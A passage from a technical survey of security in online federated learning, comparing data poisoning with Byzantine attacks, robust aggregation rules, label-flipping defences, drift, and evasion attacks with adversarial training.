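An online client predicts before it trains, so its prediction errors are already errors on new data, and generalisation error in the sense of Boudou and colleagues does not arise. They draw a similar distinction, noting that the 2024 result covers streaming data and their own covers datasets collected in advance.

For streams, the 2024 result is therefore more relevant, and it shows no difference in order between the two threats. It also covers data poisoners who react to the model. The lower bound needs only fixed false data and the upper bound holds against Byzantine clients that see everything, so the effect of an adaptive data poisoner must lie between the two. However, the proof assumes that each honest client's data source never changes, that every client reports in every round, and that the step size eventually shrinks.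 PSO-Fed keeps its step size constant and receives updates from only a few clients at a time.

The regret bounds of Dong and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. In their three-client example, fixed false labels are enough to cause linear regret, and their sublinear bound against Byzantine clients also covers poisoned data. Data poisoning and Byzantine attacks can therefore differ in the size of the regret but not in whether it is linear.

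An attacker on a live stream can choose each false example after seeing the current model, and the published bound for data poisoning does not account for this. Stability still matters in a stream because it measures how far one honest example can alter later predictions.

The bound comes from tracking the distance between the models of two training runs, one on $S$ and one on $S'$. Clients that SMEA selects in both runs compute their gradients from the same data, apart from the one changed example, and for convex losses these steps do not increase that distance. In each run, at most $f$ of the selected clients are not selected in the other, and each contributes a gradient of norm at most $C$. The distance therefore grows by at most $2\mu C f/(n-f)$ per round.

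If the attacker reacts, a poisoned client may hold different data in the two runs, and only honest clients can count as shared. Up to $2f$ selected clients per run then have no counterpart, which doubles the growth. It still cannot exceed $2\mu C$, because an average of gradients no longer than $C$ is itself no longer than $C$. Leaving out the $1/N$ term again, this gives

$$\varepsilon \le 2\mu C^2T\,\min\left(\frac{2f}{n-f},\,1\right).$$

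This bound is unpublished and comes from modifying the published proof. It suggests that reacting to the model at most doubles the poisoner's effect on stability, as long as gradients stay bounded. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, however, the poisoner's limit rises from 1.33 to 2, above the 1.71 that Byzantine clients are known to reach, so the gap is no longer proved. The same is true with five out of 50, where the poisoner's limit is 0.44 and the gap was already small. The gap is still proved if more than about 44% of clients are malicious. With 49 out of 100, for example, Byzantine clients can reach 3.47, while the poisoner is still limited to 2.

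The remaining gap depends on bounded gradients, but the gradients in the running example are unbounded because they grow with the inputs and labels. The false label of 48 shows that a poisoner can then copy an oversized message too. Without a limit on records, a poisoner who knows the model has neither of the disadvantages in the proof.

Both stability bounds grow with $T$, so for a system that runs indefinitely they eventually become too large to be informative. Boudou and colleagues obtained upper bounds that do not grow with time for losses that curve upwards in every direction, as the average loss in the running example does. But their lower bound for Byzantine clients uses a loss that does not curve at all, so they did not prove a gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning in this case.

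These proofs assume a limit on the number of malicious clients among those that report, and random selection can exceed it. In the running example, only 10% of the clients are malicious, but the server receives updates from five clients per round. At least two of those five are malicious in about 7% of rounds, and at least three in about 0.5%. When at least three are malicious, they form a majority, and none of the guarantees for robust rules applies.

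Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptography to force Byzantine clients to behave like data poisoners. Each client would prove, without revealing its data, that it computed its update correctly from a dataset it had committed to beforehand. An online client cannot commit to data that have not yet arrived, but it could commit to each example on arrival, and a check on the range of values could then rule out oversized messages. The attacker could still choose the example after seeing the model, unless the client had to commit before receiving the latest parameters.

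## Defences against poisoned training data

The server cannot see the examples behind a client's message, so most defences compare the messages and discard or limit those that stand out. This works well against a message whose values are all five, but less well against poisoned data. A client with false labels may send a message that looks like the others, while an honest client's message may stand out because its data is unusual.

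### How robust aggregation rules work

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, tested four common robust aggregation rules. Suppose $n$ clients send updates and the server expects $m$ of them to be malicious.

- The median sorts the values that the clients sent for one parameter and takes the middle one. It does this separately for every parameter.
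- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum compares whole messages. For each message, it adds up the distances to the $n-m-2$ nearest others. The message with the smallest total becomes the new model.
- Multi-Krum calculates the same totals but averages the $n-m$ messages with the smallest ones.

Suppose five clients report the first parameter of the running example, with $m=1$. Four are honest and send 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.52. The 0.52 comes from a household with electric heating, whose demand responds more strongly to the weather. The table shows the result of each rule for three versions of the fifth client. The target is the average of the honest clients' values.

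| Fifth client sends | Honest average | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (honest) | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.410 | 0.423 |
| 0.32 (false label) | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.410 | 0.390 |
| 5 (false message) | 0.440 | 1.352 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.440 |

When all five clients are honest, every robust rule gives a result that differs from the average, because each one ignores the household with electric heating or reduces its influence. Every robust rule does far better than the mean against the false message.

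The false label causes the most trouble. It lowers the client's parameter to 0.32, as in the first round of the running example, and 0.32 is closer to the ordinary values than 0.52 is. Multi-Krum therefore keeps the false value and discards the honest household's, which gives the worst result in that row, while the plain mean gives the best.

All four rules also need several values of the same parameter to compare. If the five selected clients exchange one parameter each, the server receives only about one value per parameter in a round.

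### When the plain mean does better

The second row of the table illustrates a general result by Peng and colleagues, which depends on two distances. The heterogeneity, $\xi$, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average of the honest clients' gradients. The disturbance, $A$, is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average.

If a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, the plain mean differs from the honest clients' average by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule guarantees an error of at most $\rho\,\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule. No rule can achieve a $\rho$ below the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

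The same arithmetic applies to the parameter values in the table. In the second row, $\delta$ is 0.2, the false value is 0.12 from the honest average, and the most unusual honest value is 0.08 from it. The mean is off by $0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.024$. The smallest error bound any robust rule could guarantee is $\frac{1}{3}\times 0.08 \approx 0.027$. In the third row, $A$ is 4.56 and the mean is off by 0.912.

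A Byzantine client can make $A$ as large as it likes, so the mean has no guarantee against it. But in softmax regression, false labels can cause only a bounded disturbance. Peng and colleagues used this bound to analyse training with momentum in which every client reports in every round. They assume that the loss has a lower limit, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that $\xi$, $A$ and the random variation between a client's examples are all bounded, but they do not require the loss to be convex.

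After many rounds, the average squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at a minimum, remains at most of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of

$$\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

unless it knows which clients are malicious. The mean is therefore as good as any rule, up to a constant factor, when $A$ is no larger than about $\xi$. The next table gives the bounds for $A$ and $\xi$ of the same order, in units of $\xi^2$ and without constant factors. Centred clipping shortens messages that lie far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly removes the message farthest from the average.

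| Rule | Bound | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

These are upper limits, so a rule may do better than its limit. The trimmed mean and FABA also match the best possible order when few clients are malicious, so the advantage of the mean is clearest when many are.

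The comparison also depends on honest clients having very different data. Peng and colleagues proved that $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order in softmax regression if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. Even then, with ten classes and nine honest clients, their bounds allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$. In their experiments, $A$ and $\xi$ were close.

At the other extreme, all honest clients in the running example share the same true parameters, so with equal input variances $\xi$ is zero, while reversed labels give $A=2$. With 10% malicious clients, $\delta^2A^2$ is 0.04, equal to the error that reversed labels added under plain averaging. If the server instead took the median of one-step messages from all 50 clients, the bias would add only about 0.0002 to the error, according to a calculation that assumes Gaussian inputs and ignores random scatter.

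Experiments on MNIST show both effects. Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network with ten clients, one of which replaced each digit's label $b$ with $9-b$. They used a parameter $\beta$ to vary how the classes were spread over the clients, with smaller values giving a more uneven spread. The comparison includes LFighter, a filter against flipped labels that Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022). The entries are accuracies in per cent.

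| $\beta$ | Labels flipped by the malicious client | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The mean was best on the most uneven data, whatever share of its labels the malicious client flipped. But at $\beta=0.1$, it was 11 points behind FABA and LFighter when the client flipped all its labels. The paper's title calls the mean "more robust", which therefore holds only for highly uneven data. The last row matters to an operator who has no evidence of an attack, because the trimmed mean alone loses more than 14 points there.

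According to Peng and colleagues, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) found that the mean withstands poisoning in production systems. That study assumed that attackers control fewer than 0.1% of clients, and it offered no theory. At 0.1%, reversed labels would add only 0.000004 to the error in the running example. The finding may well hold for an application on millions of phones, but one malicious client among ten hospitals is 10% of the clients, a hundred times that limit.

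### Networks without a server

Clients can also train without a server by exchanging models directly with their neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to such networks. Each client averages its own model with its neighbours', using weights that give every client the same total influence.

The share of malicious clients in the whole network, $\delta$, can differ from $\delta_{\max}$, the largest share in any group made up of an honest client and its neighbours. For very heterogeneous data, the weighted mean has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, whatever the shape of the network. The best rule in a broad class of robust rules has an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$.

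Suppose nine honest clients form a line and each is also linked to the same malicious client. Only one client in ten is malicious, but a client at either end of the line has access to three models (its own, one honest neighbour's and the malicious client's), so $\delta_{\max}$ is a third. Ignoring constants, the bound for the robust rule is then 11 times the bound for the mean.

Robust rules have a further problem if the only path between two groups of honest clients runs through a malicious one. Rejecting the malicious client's model also cuts the groups off from each other. The weighted mean keeps them connected if the malicious client only falsifies its labels, because it still follows the protocol and passes on what it has learned from both groups, which a Byzantine client would have no reason to do.

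In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-100 with ten clients, one of them malicious, the weighted mean was the most accurate method on both networks when each client held different classes. When all clients had similar data, the robust rules did as well or slightly better. The proofs assume that each client calculates its gradient from its entire dataset, which an online client cannot do.

### Poisoned clicks in federated search

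Wang and Zuccon's experiments come closest to data poisoning in a running online federated system. Ten clients, for example hospitals that cannot share patient records, train a shared model that ranks search results. In each of 10,000 rounds, every client makes five searches, sees ten documents for each, and updates its copy of the model from its clicks. The server then combines the ten models.

The four datasets contain relevance ratings but no clicks, so Wang and Zuccon simulated the users. Three of the datasets use ratings from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant). The table gives the probability that a user who looks at a document clicks on it.

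| User | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Navigational | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Informational | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A navigational user wants one good document and usually stops after finding it. An informational user clicks on many documents, so those clicks are weak evidence of relevance. The malicious user reverses the perfect user's preferences and never stops early. These false clicks are a form of label poisoning, and they depend on the model because the attacker can click only on documents the current model displays.

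The damage grew with the share of malicious clients, and so did the difficulty of defending against them.

| Malicious clients | Without a defence | With a robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Small loss of ranking quality | Almost no benefit; Krum helped on one dataset of the four |
| 20% | Clear loss with navigational and informational users | Krum helped in most cases, the trimmed mean and median less |
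| 30% | Larger loss | The median no longer helped with informational users |
| 40% | Largest loss, now considerable even with perfect users | The trimmed mean also failed with informational users, and Krum did on one large dataset |

Krum and Multi-Krum generally did better than the other two rules, except on the smallest dataset. Noisy clicks weakened every defence. Honest informational users already send updates that differ widely, which makes a malicious one harder to recognise.

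Wang and Zuccon also tested two kinds of model poisoning. "Little is Enough", the hidden-shift attack, did less damage than false clicks in all but one case. Fang's attack estimates which way the model would move without an attack and pushes it the opposite way, as far as the aggregation rule allows. It did more damage than false clicks against the same robust rule.

Fang's attack was strongest when the attackers could see every honest update, but with 30% or 40% malicious clients it worked about as well when they knew only their own updates. Data poisoning, which only required clicking on the wrong documents, was weaker than the best model poisoning but stronger than a well-known alternative.

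Some defences also lowered ranking quality when there was no attack. Wang and Zuccon attribute this loss to Krum and the median in one place, and to Krum and the trimmed mean in another. They plot the losses but do not give numerical values, so an operator cannot easily weigh them against the protection the defences provide. With 10% malicious clients, the loss from using Krum outweighed the protection it gave.

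The defences were tested under favourable conditions. Every client reported in every round, the server knew how many clients were malicious, and the simulated users never changed their habits. The experiments measured ranking quality on held-out test searches, not on the results that users saw during training, so they do not show how much harm the users suffered.

### Defences aimed at flipped labels

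A defence can look for the specific traces that flipped labels leave. LFighter looks for them in the last layer of a neural network, which has one output per class. For each output $i$, the error that drives learning is

$$p_i - y_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a picture shows a dog and 20% sure that it shows a cat. With the true label, the errors are −0.2 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". If a malicious client labels the picture "cat", they are 0.8 and −0.8. The signs are opposite, and the contrast grows as the model improves.

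This contrast almost disappears in the update as a whole. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network of 11 million parameters twice, first with honest labels and then with one class relabelled as another. The angle between the two complete updates was 0.41 degrees, but it was 115 degrees for the parameters connected to the two affected classes.

LFighter finds the two outputs with the largest gradients, keeps only the parameters connected to them, and sorts the clients into two groups. It discards the group that is smaller or more tightly packed, because attackers with the same goal send similar updates. It needs no clean data on the server and no estimate of the number of attackers. In tests on images and film reviews, it remained effective when up to half of the clients were malicious.

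LFighter requires the server to know roughly how uneven the clients' data are. If each client holds only one class, LFighter forms many groups instead of two and treats any client that fits none of them as suspicious. This worked when ten clients held each class. It probably would not work in the most uneven tests by Peng and colleagues, where only one client held each class, because an honest client would have no others to group with.

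An online client that learns from one example per round would look like a client with only one class of data, and that class would change from round to round. LFighter also has no direct counterpart for regression, where there is one output and no pair of classes to compare.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use a different signal. Each client measures how accurately the current shared model predicts its own labels, and reports that accuracy with its update. A client with flipped labels should report a low figure, because the model mostly agrees with the honest clients. The server raises or lowers each client's trust score by

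$$0.1 \times (\text{average accuracy} - \text{client's accuracy})^2 .$$

A client's score falls if the client is below average and rises if it is above. The score also determines how much weight the client's model receives. From the third round on, the server counts the rounds in which a client's score is below a threshold, and permanently excludes the client after six such rounds.

AntiFLipper needs no clean data either, but it relies on software that the client cannot tamper with, because a Byzantine client could otherwise falsely report a normal accuracy. Rahman and colleagues suggest protected hardware or remote checks on the client's software, and treat such protection as a condition for using the method.

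When 40% of clients were malicious, AntiFLipper identified all of them within 18 rounds and excluded no honest clients. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy averaged 68.2% over the training rounds, versus 64.6% for LFighter and 51.0% for plain averaging. Accuracy also held up when the attack began halfway through training or occurred once every 15 rounds. These tests used only moderately uneven data, and the attackers did not try to keep their accuracy near the average by flipping fewer labels.

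The count of low scores never resets, which matters more in an endless stream than in 100 or 200 rounds of training. If an honest client's score fell below the threshold by chance in 1% of rounds, its count would reach six after 600 rounds on average, or 25 days for an hourly electricity forecast.

Results from different papers are hard to combine because each paper chooses its own attacks. Jebreel and colleagues flipped the labels of a single digit in evenly distributed MNIST data, and plain averaging coped well. Rahman and colleagues, who also used 100 clients, swapped the labels of all ten digits in pairs, and plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of only 51.9%.

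In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, FLPoison, to address this problem. It runs 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions, with three training algorithms and different degrees of heterogeneity. Eight of the attacks falsify messages, and five combine false data with manipulated training. Just two corrupt only the data: label flipping, and a backdoor attack that adds a small pattern to images and relabels them. Neither of these two reacts to the current model, as a patient attacker on a stream could.

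### Filtering single examples

Robust rules apply to a client's whole message, but a client can also check each example before training on it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies such filters for a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time.

The simplest filter rejects inputs whose norm exceeds a limit. A second measures the distance from an input $\mathbf{x}$ to the centre of the class named on its label. The third, called the slab filter, measures that distance only along the line connecting the two class centres, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$. It accepts an example with label $y$ if

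$$\left|(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_y)\right| \le \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Let the centres be at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and consider an example at (0.9, 3). With a positive label, its slab score is 0.2, because it is close to the positive centre in the direction that separates the classes. With a negative label, the score is 3.8. The distance filter barely distinguishes the two cases, since the example is about 3.0 from one centre and 3.6 from the other.

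The norm filter offers little protection. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can bring the classifier as close as it likes to any target with a modest number of examples that pass the filter. These examples all point from the current model towards the target, and getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of additional examples. A tighter limit slows the attack but also rejects more honest data.

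The same simple attack works against the other two filters if the threshold is loose enough. If the threshold is tight enough and the honest classes lie on the right side of the boundary, the attacker cannot reach the target, however many examples the filter accepts. In tests on four datasets, the slab filter could block the attacks while still accepting 70% to 80% of honest examples.

Wang and colleagues also measured errors over the whole stream, with 10% of the examples poisoned, because blocking one target model does not guarantee good predictions throughout. The slab filter was again the most effective. Error was usually lowest with thresholds that accepted 70% or 90% of honest examples, since stricter thresholds slowed learning.

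The difficulty of the task also mattered, as shown by two constructed examples in which the attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten honest ones and the only defence is a norm filter. In the first, the input is a single number, either 1 or −1. One honest example is enough for the model to learn the task, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of honest examples. In the second, the input has 10,000 entries and each honest example reveals only one of them, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

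The distance and slab filters need clean examples to calculate the class centres. A federated client would have to collect these examples itself or receive the centres from a trusted source. The filters also have to run on the client, because the server never sees the client's training examples. They can protect an honest client from a manipulated sensor or false feedback, but an attacker who controls the client would switch them off.

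### When a real change looks like an attack

The filters and most of the tests described here assume that honest data do not change over time. In a real stream, they change as people alter their habits, seasons pass, and sensors age. Wang and Zuccon suggest switching on a defence only after detecting an attack, which would avoid the loss of quality it causes when there is no attack. The detector would then have to distinguish attacks from drift, which is genuine change in the data.

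If a slab filter's threshold accepts 90% of honest examples and the scores of one class follow a normal distribution, the filter will reject more of that class's honest examples when the class moves along the line between the centres. A move of one standard deviation raises the share rejected from 10% to 26%. A move of two raises it to 64%, and a move of three to 91%. The filter still accepts the examples most like the old data, so the model learns about the change slowly. Recalculating the centres from accepted examples would help, but an attacker could then gradually move the centres too.

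Robust aggregation has the same problem when a change affects only some clients. Suppose 15 of the 50 households in the running example install solar panels, and the first input measures sunshine. Their net demand now falls with sunshine instead of rising, so their true first parameter changes from 0.447 to −0.447. The table compares plain averaging with the median, assuming that all 50 clients report in every round, inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and random scatter is negligible.

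| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First parameter settles at | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Added error, 35 households without panels | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Added error, 15 households with panels | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Added error, average of all 50 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The median gives little weight to the 15 new households, which makes their forecasts less accurate. If those 15 were attackers who had falsified their labels to produce the same relation, the median would be the better choice, because only the first of the three error rows would matter. The server could not distinguish the two cases from the messages, as in the three-client example of Dong and colleagues.

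The median would respond late to a change that spreads gradually. While fewer than half of the households have panels, the median stays closer to the old relation than the average does. Once most households have panels, the median moves closer to the new relation, and the households without panels become the outliers. A change that reaches every household at once, such as a cold spell, is easier to handle because the messages all shift together.

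Observing a client for longer does not reliably distinguish an attack from a real change in its data. AntiFLipper treats lasting low accuracy as a sign of flipped labels, but households with new solar panels would show the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client with persistently unusual data can look the same as an attacker, and that the server may exclude it. They reported no false alarms, but they tested only clients whose data never changed, so this result does not show how often false alarms would occur under drift.

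An operator therefore needs evidence from outside the training process. In the solar example, inspecting a few of the 15 households would show whether the panels exist. Without such a check, the aggregation rule chosen beforehand determines whether the system will ignore data from a real minority or accept data from a false one.

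## Evasion, or altered inputs at prediction time

An evasion attack does not require a malicious client during training. Every client can be honest, so robust aggregation rules have no malicious messages to reject, and even a perfectly trained model can fail on altered inputs.

### What a small alteration does to a perfect model

Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each entry of the input by at most $e$. Changing entry $i$ by $e$ moves the prediction by $e$ times the size of the weight $w_i$, and the attacker can choose the direction each time so that all the changes add up. The largest possible shift is therefore

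$$e\sum_i |w_i| .$$

In the running example, the five weights of 0.447 add up to 2.236. With $e = 0.1$, the attacker can shift every prediction by 0.224, which adds 0.05 to the squared error. This more than quadruples the total, from the unavoidable 0.015 to 0.065. A change of 0.1 is only 9% to 22% of the standard deviation of an honest input, depending on the client. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel and add only 0.01.

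This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot tell whether the honest prediction would have been too high or too low. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, proved that an attacker who does know can raise the squared error to

$$\left(|y - \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}| + e\sum_i |w_i|\right)^2 .$$

For a client with average variances and Gaussian noise, the mean of this expression is 0.109. Someone attacking a forecast rarely knows the true value in advance, so 0.065 is more realistic.

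The damage grows with the number of inputs. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with $m$ inputs that each carry a little information about the target. As $m$ increases, the ordinary error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, while the error under attack grows in proportion to $m$. If the running example had 500 equal weights instead of five, and $\mathbf{w}^\star$ still had length 1, changes of 0.1 would add 5 to the squared error, which is seven times the error of a model that always predicts zero.

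An attacker needs only the signs of the weights to attack the linear model. One of them can be inferred from the common knowledge that cold weather raises electricity demand, so access to the model adds little. Neural networks are different because the most damaging change depends on the particular input and on many parameters at once. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite a case in which changes too small to notice made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

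### Inside and outside attackers

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that federation increases the need for defences against attackers who know the model's parameters, because every client receives the model.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much being inside the federation helps an attacker. They used three datasets, CIFAR-10, CelebA (face images) and Fake News (news article text), and divided each unevenly among 40 clients. An inside attacker altered inputs to fool its own model and then passed them to the other clients. An outside attacker did the same with a substitute model, trained separately from a different random starting point. Both used projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that increase the model's loss and keeps the total change within a limit.

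In the three kinds of training compared, clients either shared one model, trained alone on their own data, or used personalised models, each a different mixture of three shared models. The table gives the accuracy without a defence.

| Data | Model | Clean inputs | Inside attack | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
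| CelebA | Shared | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| | Personalised | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | Shared | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Inside attackers fooled the shared model every time because their copy was identical to the victim's. On CIFAR-10, the outside attacker succeeded almost as often, so an operator would gain little there by keeping the model secret. Local models resisted the attacks best, but on CIFAR-10 they also misclassified most clean images.

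The altered inputs came from the attacker's data, but clean accuracy was measured on the victim's own data. Some of the accuracy drop for local and personalised models may therefore come from unfamiliar data rather than from the alterations, which would make these models look more vulnerable than they are.

### Adversarial training

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training. For each training example, the client searches for the permitted alteration $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that causes the greatest loss, and then trains on the altered input with its true label. In symbols, it looks for parameters that achieve

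$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\; \ell(\mathbf{w};\, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta},\, y)\right].$$

For linear regression, Ribeiro and Schön's formula solves the inner search exactly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the result closely resembles the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets the weights of dispensable inputs to zero.

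The running example has no dispensable inputs, so adversarial training can only shrink all five weights. For a client with average variances and $e = 0.1$, shrinking them by about 4% is best. This lowers the error under attack from 0.109 to 0.106 and raises the clean error from 0.015 to 0.016. A condition proved by Ribeiro and colleagues implies that the best defended model always predicts zero if the attacker can change each entry by 0.46 or more, just over half the standard deviation of a typical input.

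Neural networks gain much more. Kim and colleagues had each client alter half of its training data, first with a single shared model and then with personalised ones. They call the version with personalised models pFedDef.

| Data | Adversarial training with | Clean inputs | Inside attack | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| | Personalised models | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
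| CelebA | Shared model | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | Personalised models | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Shared model | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| | Personalised models | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

When clients shared one model, adversarial training stopped most attacks by outsiders but far fewer by insiders, who have the hardened model and can search it for remaining weaknesses. Personalised models differ between clients, so an altered input that works against the attacker's own model is less likely to work against the victim's.

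The 60% gain that Kim and colleagues report is a rise in accuracy under inside attack from 0.30 to 0.48 on CIFAR-10, relative to adversarial training with a shared model. Clean accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the undefended shared model, and accuracy under outside attack fell from 0.77 to 0.62. An operator who expects mostly outside attackers would do better with the adversarially trained shared model on this dataset. On CelebA, accuracy under inside attack almost doubled with no loss of clean accuracy.

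Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each altered image in these tests took ten steps, each requiring a gradient. pFedDef lets clients with spare capacity generate more altered examples to make up for clients that lack the capacity, but it has to train three shared models instead of one.

### Do differences between clients protect them?

An attacker who belongs to the federation may still be unable to read the model. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, note that applications such as Google's keyboard encrypt or seal off local training, so a user would have to break into the app to read the model. They studied clients that behave honestly during training and later use their own data to train a substitute model. No defence during training can identify these clients, because they do nothing wrong until training is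 over.

Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients. Using only images that both the substitute and the real model had classified correctly, they measured the transfer rate, the share of successful attacks on the substitute that also fool the real model. The rate was about 36% with one client's data, provided the attacker used a pretrained network and standard data augmentation. It was about 80% with seven clients' data, and a stronger attack exceeded 80% with data from three clients.

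Attacks transferred less often when more clients took part, when their data were more uneven, and when the server averaged more clients per round. Li and colleagues therefore suggest averaging more clients per round as a defence. The attacker can undo much of this protection by training the substitute in the same federated way, which raised the transfer rate to up to 99% when the attacker had data from enough clients.

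Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, offer a theory of the effect of uneven data. Let $\mathbf{p}_A$ and $\mathbf{p}_V$ list the shares of each class in the attacker's and the victim's data. For an altered input $\mathbf{x}'$ with true label $y$, their bound has the form

$$\left|\ell(\mathbf{w}_A;\mathbf{x}',y) - \ell(\mathbf{w}_V;\mathbf{x}',y)\right| \le K\,\lVert\mathbf{p}_V - \mathbf{p}_A\rVert ,$$

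where $K$ depends on the step size, the number of local training steps and the size of the gradients. If the two clients have similar class shares, an input that causes a large loss for the attacker's model must also cause a large loss for the victim's. The bound gives no protection to dissimilar clients, because it limits how far the losses can differ without requiring them to differ at all. It also treats clients as if only their class shares differed, although two clients with identical shares still hold different images.

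Dissimilar data may give little protection, as the experiments by Xiong and colleagues show. The loss gap tended to grow with the difference in class shares, with a rank correlation of more than 0.4, but the accuracy of undefended models under attack stayed below 1% even with uneven data. Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from heterogeneity, probably because their attacker trained a substitute from scratch. In the 2026 tests, the attacker and the victim both started each round from the same shared model, and a penalty kept their models close to it. Uneven data can protect a client only if they lead to a substantially different model.

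The two papers also differ on whether federated models are more robust than centrally trained ones. Li and colleagues report that they are when both have the same clean accuracy. After adversarial training to about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the federated model was 36% accurate against an attacker who knew its parameters, and the central model was 23% accurate. But they had to stop the central training early to match the clean accuracies. When both models finished training, the central model was more accurate on clean images (89% against 81%) and under attack (46% against 39%). On ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, the federated model was more robust whether or not central training was stopped early.

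Xiong and colleagues treat central training as the upper limit for their defence. The defence splits each image into components of different strength, learns to reduce those that attackers exploit, and adds adversarial training. Against one attack on images of house numbers divided evenly among clients, it scored 49% with the VGG11 network, compared with 43% for ordinary federated adversarial training and 90% for central training. With a different network on CIFAR-10, it matched central training at 84%. The gain over ordinary adversarial training was largest on unevenly divided CIFAR-10, at five to nine percentage points.

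The findings conflict most directly on how uneven data affect adversarial training of a shared model. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy under inside attack rose as the clients' data became more uneven. Xiong and colleagues found that it fell, from about 82% to 48% for VGG11 on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different attacks, training methods and limits on the alterations, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the conflict.

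### When the model keeps changing

All of these tests attacked a model that had finished training. In an online system, the model may change after the attacker designs an altered input and before the victim runs the model on it.

For the linear model, this delay matters only if a weight changes sign. If one of the five weights in the running example changed sign and the attacker still used the old sign, the shift would fall from 0.224 to 0.134 and the added error from 0.05 to 0.018. Ordinary training noise will not change a weight's sign, because at a step size of 0.1 the parameters of a client that learns mostly alone vary by about 0.03 around 0.447. The differences between clients' copies under partial sharing therefore offer no protection either.

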